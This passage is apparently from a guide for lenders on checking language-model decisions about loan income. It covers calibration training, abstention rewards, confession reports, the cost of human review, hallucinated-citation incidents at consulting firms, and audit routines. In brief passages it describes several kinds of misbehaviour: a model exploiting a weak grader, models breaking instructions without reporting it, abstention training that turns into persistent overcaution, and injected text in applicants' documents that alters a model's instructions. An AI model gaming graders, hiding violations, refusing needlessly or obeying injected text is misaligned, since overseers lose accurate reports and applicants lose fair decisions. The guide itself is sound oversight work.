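If the errors were independent, the models would share about one (20 × 20/500 = 0.8), and the second model would be well worth its cost. If they share more than 12, it is cheaper to have people review all 500 files for $12,500. The models are likely to share errors on confusing payslips, because both process the same layout and were trained on similar text. The Dutch case in which all three models misjudged the debtor's knowledge is a small example of shared error. The lender should choose a second model by counting shared errors on its own test files, since a slightly less accurate model that makes different mistakes may catch more of the first model's errors.

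The two models also have to answer separately, because the second may adopt the first one's answer if it sees it. Giving them different evidence helps more. For example, the first model can read the payslips while the second finds the salary deposits in the bank statements.

Comparing only the verdicts of two models can hide a mistake in the reasons given. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, give the example of a mortgage refusal that is correct but cites a limit of 0.7 when the real limit is 0.6. A second model could agree with the refusal without anyone noticing the wrong limit. Pesaranghader and Li also warn against using a second model's token probabilities as the first model's confidence, because those probabilities measure the second model's uncertainty.

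### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest check is to ask the same model whether its answer is right. Unless the prompt adds new information, the model processes the same file again, along with its earlier answer. If it confused pay before and after tax the first time, it has nothing new to help it tell them apart the second time.

A check can also introduce errors. Suppose the model reconsiders all 500 test files, corrects half of its 20 errors and changes 5% of its 480 right answers to wrong ones. It gains 10 right answers and loses 24, so accuracy falls from 96% to 93.2%. At that correction rate, the check raises accuracy only if it changes fewer than about 2% of the right answers to wrong ones, and this threshold is lower for more accurate models.

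Asking a model to reflect more also does little to calibrate its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) told a small reasoning model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.3%.

Reasoning models changed this partly because rewarding correct final answers also encourages them to recheck a step when that helps, so they often correct themselves before answering. Self-correction works best when a step is easy to test, as in letter counting. Damani and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models were still overconfident, and sometimes became more so with deeper reasoning, although reflection improved calibration in some cases.

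Having the model take a second look is more useful to a lender if the model receives new information. For example, code can check a payslip's figures and return the message "deductions and pay after tax do not add up to pay before tax". The model can then reread the payslip, and if the figures still don't match, a person takes over.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train a model to give better confidence figures. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

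R = o − (q − o)².

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99, and a wrong one earns 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on one kind of question. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 99%, the average falls to about 0.21. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means stating the true probability gives the best average reward.

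With accurate confidence, the average reward is p², where p is the probability of being right, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, so training could favor deliberate mistakes.

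Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with accompanying passages and removed some or all of the passages needed to answer from two-thirds of the examples. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
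| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other tasks it halved the error, but the stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The penalty improved ranking less than it improved calibration. On the training task, the new confidence figures had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness.

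In a similar experiment on mathematics, the researchers first trained one version of the model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. That version had the best calibration on other tasks, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. A lender should therefore retest a model's accuracy after any training meant to improve its calibration.

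Later attempts have had less success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were lightly tuned, so they show only that the method doesn't work automatically. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that models trained with the Brier penalty still mostly gave high, round confidence figures and were overconfident overall.

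*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes such problems to a conflict between the training adjustments that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration, and proposes separating them. This explanation is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible output but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

Training with the Brier penalty also does little to correct small errors around a lender's threshold of 97.5%. Stating q instead of the true probability p adds (q − p)² to the average penalty, so stating 99% when the truth is 97% adds only 0.0004, even though the lender would then automate a decision it should have reviewed.

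### Rewarding abstention

A developer can instead train the model to decline to answer by scoring an abstention above a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When wrong answers and abstentions both score −1, training does not favor abstaining if none of the compared answers is right. With the three-part reward, it does, because abstaining scores higher than answering wrongly. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval.

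| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Abstentions scored as wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-part reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Compared with the two-part reward, the three-part reward cut wrong answers by 29 points and right answers by 8. That is a good trade for a lender if an error costs it far more than a review. But only 70% of the answers the model chose to give were right, and the reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, far below the lender's threshold.

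*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But how often models abstain is hard to control. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information on both answerable and unanswerable questions. As the unanswerable share rose from 0 to 30%, one model's refusals rose from 0.5% to 52.2% and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model with preparatory training refused only 1.8% of questions at the same 30% share.

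Both extremes can result from the way training compares a model's attempts at the same question. *KARL* (2026) explains that if the model abstains in every attempt, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing more from that question. Early overcaution can therefore become permanent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the opposite case. If the model answers in every attempt, a larger penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally and has no effect. The paper's own training experiments were inconclusive, but a separate program, trained to choose which answers to show, increased coverage and reduced risk. The study used one family of models and short trivia questions, but it further supports setting the hand-over point outside the model.

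Stating the penalty in the prompt during training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In preliminary experiments, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the required confidence from one training question to the next, but the trained model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. A lender also can't assume that a model trained to be cautious on trivia questions will be cautious with payslips. *CalibraRL* (2026) trained models to abstain when retrieved passages were inadequate, and found that results on a new dataset depended on which dataset the model had been trained on.

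### Reporting faults separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of training, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and what it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not lower the model's reward.

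In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences with those word counts, but the labels were wrong, and its report included this error. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could exploit. The main answers got worse during training, but the reports became more accurate.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken instructions in half of the cases, it would have failed to report about 9% of the violations.

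This method addresses self-knowledge, but it reveals faults rather than preventing them. OpenAI found that nearly all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognized its mistake. The lender's most common errors may be of that kind. A model that mistook $3,600 for the pay after tax would probably report that it had followed the income rule. A confession would be more useful for revealing that the model skipped a document or guessed a date. The experiment was a small proof of concept, and a lender can't train a commercial model this way itself. It can ask for such a report in its prompt, but the published results come from a model trained to write one.

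## Human review and monitoring in use

Reviewers miss some of the errors in the files they check, and the share they miss determines which files are worth checking. The earlier cost calculations assumed that reviewers catch every error.

### What imperfect review costs

Suppose the invented lender's reviewers catch 60% of the model's errors and never change a right answer to a wrong one. In the lender's test, 12 of the 400 answers marked with 99% confidence and 8 of the 100 marked with 90% were wrong.

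| Policy for the 500 test files | Wrong answers used | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 8 | $8,000 | $12,500 | $20,500 |
| Automate everything | 20 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Review only the 100 files marked 90% | 15.2 | $15,200 | $2,500 | $17,700 |

With perfect reviewers, checking every file was the cheapest policy. With these reviewers, it costs more than having no review at all.

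If the model is wrong on a share *e* of the files in a group and reviewers catch a share *k* of those errors, each review prevents *k* × *e* errors on average. It pays for itself if

1,000 × *k* × *e* > 25, which means *k* > 0.025/*e*.

For the files marked 99%, *e* is 3%, so reviewers would have to catch more than about 83% of the errors. For the files marked 90%, *e* is 8%, so they would have to catch only more than about 31%. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the hand-over threshold falls from 97.5% to 1 − 25/600, or 95.8%, and the model should answer alone when its answer is more likely than that to be right.

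The lender can gain a lot from better reviewing. If more time per file raised the catch rate from 60% to 90%, reviewers would catch another 2.4 errors in the 100 less certain files. The lender could therefore spend up to $24 more on each file, almost doubling the cost of a review. Reviewers can also introduce errors. At the 60% catch rate, they prevent $4,800 in losses on these 100 files for $2,500, but if they also changed three right answers to wrong ones, the review would cost more than it saved.

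### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the model's summary, "pay after tax $3,600, meets the minimum", can't tell that $3,600 is the pay before tax. They need the payslip, preferably open at the page the figure came from. In a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, reported by Lu and Zhang in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators made significantly better loan decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanation.

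Reviewers also need time. If a reviewer costs $50 an hour, $25 pays for half an hour. If a backlog cuts that to five minutes, the reviewer can find the figure on the page but probably can't compare it with three months of bank deposits. Reviewers also need to know the lender's rules and the common payslip formats well enough to recognise a mistake.

Reviewers must be able to overrule the model without asking a manager, and doing so shouldn't count against their targets. According to National Law Review, the OCC doesn't regard approval by clicking a button as meaningful oversight. Review in name only can make matters worse by making the model seem more credible. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), an experiment at a large European savings bank, customers followed investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say than when it came from AI alone. The banker's involvement did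 not lower the quality of the advice in that experiment, but customers might trust a banker just as much even if the banker had checked nothing.

Finally, reviewers should form their own view before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two errors people make with automated advice. They follow incorrect advice, such as accepting $3,600 as pay after tax, or they overlook a problem the system did not flag, such as a missing payslip. Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance on it. In the income check, the reviewer can enter the pay figure and a "yes" or "no", and the software then shows the model's answer only if it differs.

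Reviewers may pay less attention as the model improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a theoretical model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a person working with a stronger system can produce worse results. Suppose a new model halves the lender's errors from 20 to 10, but reviewers grow complacent and catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. If they check every file, eight errors get through with either model.

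*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. This awareness is useful, but loan reviewers also need the applicant's payslip and time to read it.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

Without a source document, people have to judge an answer largely by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 US participants a set of questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities.

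The models' confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of their actual confidence. People's trust followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

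Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's ratings in these cases were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. In both experiments, most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

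The experiment used old models, and its participants were not professionals reviewing loan files. It is most relevant to the parts of a credit memo that are hard to check, such as an opinion on a borrower's management. Software can label these parts based on measured accuracy, such as "8 in 100 answers like this were wrong", so that the stated confidence doesn't depend on the model's wording. The label will still miss many errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that in published tests on factual questions, confidence signals still mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85.

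### Experiments with loan officers

Most experiments with loan officers have used algorithms that predict default. These experiments show how loan officers treat a machine's advice, but not how often they notice that a language model has misread a payslip. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is a registered trial that would give bank loan officers an assistant built from general AI models. That would be closer to the invented lender's situation.

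*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. These results are a reason to doubt that human judgment always improves a decision, though the experiment did not test people working with an algorithm.

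*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm worked together on loan applications. The combination made better decisions than either alone. Lu explains in ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the gains came from a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. When evaluators could see the factors behind the recommendations, they overruled only slightly more often but were better at choosing which recommendations to overrule. They noticed when the factors seemed to contradict each other.

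Extra information does not always help reviewers. In a pilot study on peer-to-peer lending, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants who also saw a predicted outcome tended to be worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task. A page number next to the pay figure makes checking that easy, but a fluent paragraph of reasons doesn't, especially since a language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

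*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested whether people make better lending decisions when they see less detailed AI output. In the experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors decided on simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI output, some saw an exact risk score, and others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With the threshold set at 50%, decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the exact score and 6 points more accurate than with no AI output.

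However, the participants had no useful information beyond what the algorithm had, so they did best by following it. The result supports marking a file "check this" instead of showing an exact probability. But a reviewer with the payslip has better information than the model's answer, so the lender should still hide that answer until the reviewer has read the payslip.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a Chinese small-business lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation and interviewing the applicant. The officers' changes raised estimated profit in 52% of cases, but on average lowered it by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed. Officers did better when they recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help. They did worse when they knew the borrower, were behind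 on their targets, had a complex case or were tired. Complexity and fatigue accounted for more of the differences than the other factors, which supports protecting reviewers' time.

These profit figures depend on a calculation of what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI. In slides published by ABFER, a discussant objects that the calculation assumes the same risk of default even if the AI would have set a different loan amount, interest rate or term. The evidence on when officers do better or worse is therefore more useful than the exact average.

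The way a lender pays its officers also affects what information they choose to look at. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's risk predictions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal a penalty for non-white or female borrowers. A lender that wants reviewers to find discrimination can't reward them only for repayment.

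### Fabricated references in a professional report

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte completed a report for an Australian government department on the IT system behind its welfare compliance rules. According to Paoli (2025), the $290,000 report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the fee.

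In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said that staff had used generative AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. A lender would probably classify both tasks as low-risk drafting. The staff had been trained to use AI and were supposed to check its output against the sources. Their review corrected some errors but missed others. Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his colleagues.

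Rudge knew the field and the people cited, which gave him an advantage over a reviewer who could judge only whether a reference looked right. But anyone who searched for each cited book could have found the problem. Deloitte's September letter describes a review that missed errors, but in its apology of 14 October Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A lender can avoid such uncertainty about its own reviews by recording who checked which figure against which document.

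In June 2026, a similar mistake passed review at Founder Securities, a Chinese broker. It published a property research note that cited a 7 June 2026 State Council meeting on housing policy. No such meeting took place that day, according to 财经网's *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026). The wording matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. People in the industry suspect an AI hallucination, but nobody has established the cause. A reviewer could easily have caught the error by looking up the date on the government's website.

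In 2026, KPMG removed a report on business uses of AI from some of its websites after an outside research group found false claims in it. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* quotes the bank UBS calling the report's description of the bank's AI agents "factually incorrect".

A lender can't estimate from such cases how often review fails, because errors that reviewers catch and errors that nobody notices don't make the news. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of surveyed finance professionals believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Many of them thought it had probably happened without anyone noticing. The survey comes from Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, and it measures beliefs rather than confirmed errors.

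### A monitoring routine

If the lender automates the 80% of files with the highest confidence figures and sends the rest to reviewers, it can use the following routine.

| Check | When | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reread 100 random automated files | Every month | The error rate on files that nobody else checks |
| Give reviewers 50 files with planted errors | Spread over the year | The reviewers' catch rate |
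| Rerun the test files and matched pairs | After every change to the model or prompt | New errors and changed decisions |
| Compare overturn rates by applicant group | Every month | Groups that the model or reviewers may treat differently |

Auditors should not see the model's answers before they reread the automated files. Auditing 100 files a month at $25 each costs $30,000 a year. With an error rate of 3%, the audits should find about three errors a month. They pay for themselves if the auditors catch at least 83% of the errors and the lender can still correct them.

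The lender can use planted files to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Staff insert wrong model answers into copies of real files and mix these with the ordinary work, and the software removes them before any letter goes out. Reviewers should know that planted files exist, but not which ones they are. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the interval for their catch rate runs from 46% to 72%. That is precise enough for the lender's decision, because the whole interval lies above the 31% needed for the less certain files and below the 83% needed for the others. Staff should also check how often reviewers change correct answers, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

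The lender can rerun its tests after a change only if it knows about it, so its contract with the model's provider should require advance notice of new versions. National Law Review lists such notice among the points that the OCC encourages banks to consider.

The overturn rate is the share of the model's answers that reviewers change. If 8% of the answers are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, the overturn rate should be about 5%. If it drops to 1%, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully, and the planted files can show which is more likely.

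A difference in overturn rates between applicant groups can also have more than one cause. If reviewers overturn 3% of answers for salaried applicants and 12% for seasonal workers, the model may misread irregular payslips more often, or reviewers may be more suspicious of seasonal workers. A third person can reread a sample from both groups to find out. Staff should also compare the final decisions for each group, since reviewers can add to a disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

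#### When to stop

The lender should decide in advance which results will stop automation, because people are tempted to explain away a bad month. It could, for example, stop if a monthly audit of 100 files finds eight or more errors. If the error rate stays at 3%, this happens by chance in about 1% of months. Eight errors would put the lower end of the interval for the error rate at about 4.1%. That is close to 4.2%, the rate at which reviewing these files starts to save more than it costs if reviewers catch 60% of errors.

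If the error rate jumps to 10%, the rule has about a 79% chance of stopping automation at the first audit. If the error rate only doubles to 6%, the chance is 25%, so staff should also look at the total number of errors over several months. Some events should stop automation at once, such as finding text in an applicant's document that changes the model's instructions. While automation is off, people have to check about 670 more files a month, and the lender needs to know beforehand who will do it.

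#### Correcting past decisions

When staff find an error, they need to look for other applicants it affected. Suppose an audit shows that the model has been using pay before tax from the new payroll company's payslips. Staff can search the stored outputs for every file with payslips in that format and reread those files themselves. The lender may already have approved loans that some borrowers can't afford, so it should contact those borrowers and offer help before they miss payments.

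If the error led to refusals, the lender should reconsider the applications, correct any false reasons in its letters and tell the applicants what happened. Some will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so the lender should also decide how to compensate them for their loss.

### Why refused applicants' repayment stays unknown

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its figures can appear to improve even while it refuses many who would have repaid.

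Suppose the lender approves 8,000 applicants and 240 of them default, a rate of 3%. It then becomes stricter and refuses another 1,000, of whom 60 would have defaulted and 940 would have repaid.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Defaults | 240 | 180 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Good applicants newly refused | – | 940 |

If a default costs $2,000 and a good loan earns $200, the change avoids $120,000 in losses but gives up $188,000 in profit. The lender sees only the lower default rate and the smaller number of loans. It can't tell from its records whether 60 or 600 of the newly refused applicants would have defaulted.

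If a lender has refused nearly all seasonal workers, it has few repayment records for them, so a scoring model later trained on its past loans has little data that could correct an overestimate of their risk. Reviewers have the same problem, because they hear about the borrowers they wrongly approved but not the applicants they wrongly refused.

When officers approve loans that the AI recommended refusing, the lender can see how those borrowers repay. At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, such loans made up 61% of those that officers approved. But the officers chose these borrowers, perhaps because they seemed safer than the other applicants the AI would have refused. Their repayment may therefore make the AI's refusals look more mistaken than they were.

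A lender could get better evidence by approving a small random share of applicants just below its credit-score cut-off, provided they can afford the loan. Credit-bureau records may also show how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but only for those who got a loan elsewhere, often on different terms.

Staff can find wrong refusals in the income check by rereading the refused applicants' payslips, which are still on file. They don't need to know whether the applicants would have repaid. Because refusals are a minority of the files, a random audit would include few of them, so the lender should audit a separate sample of refusals every month.
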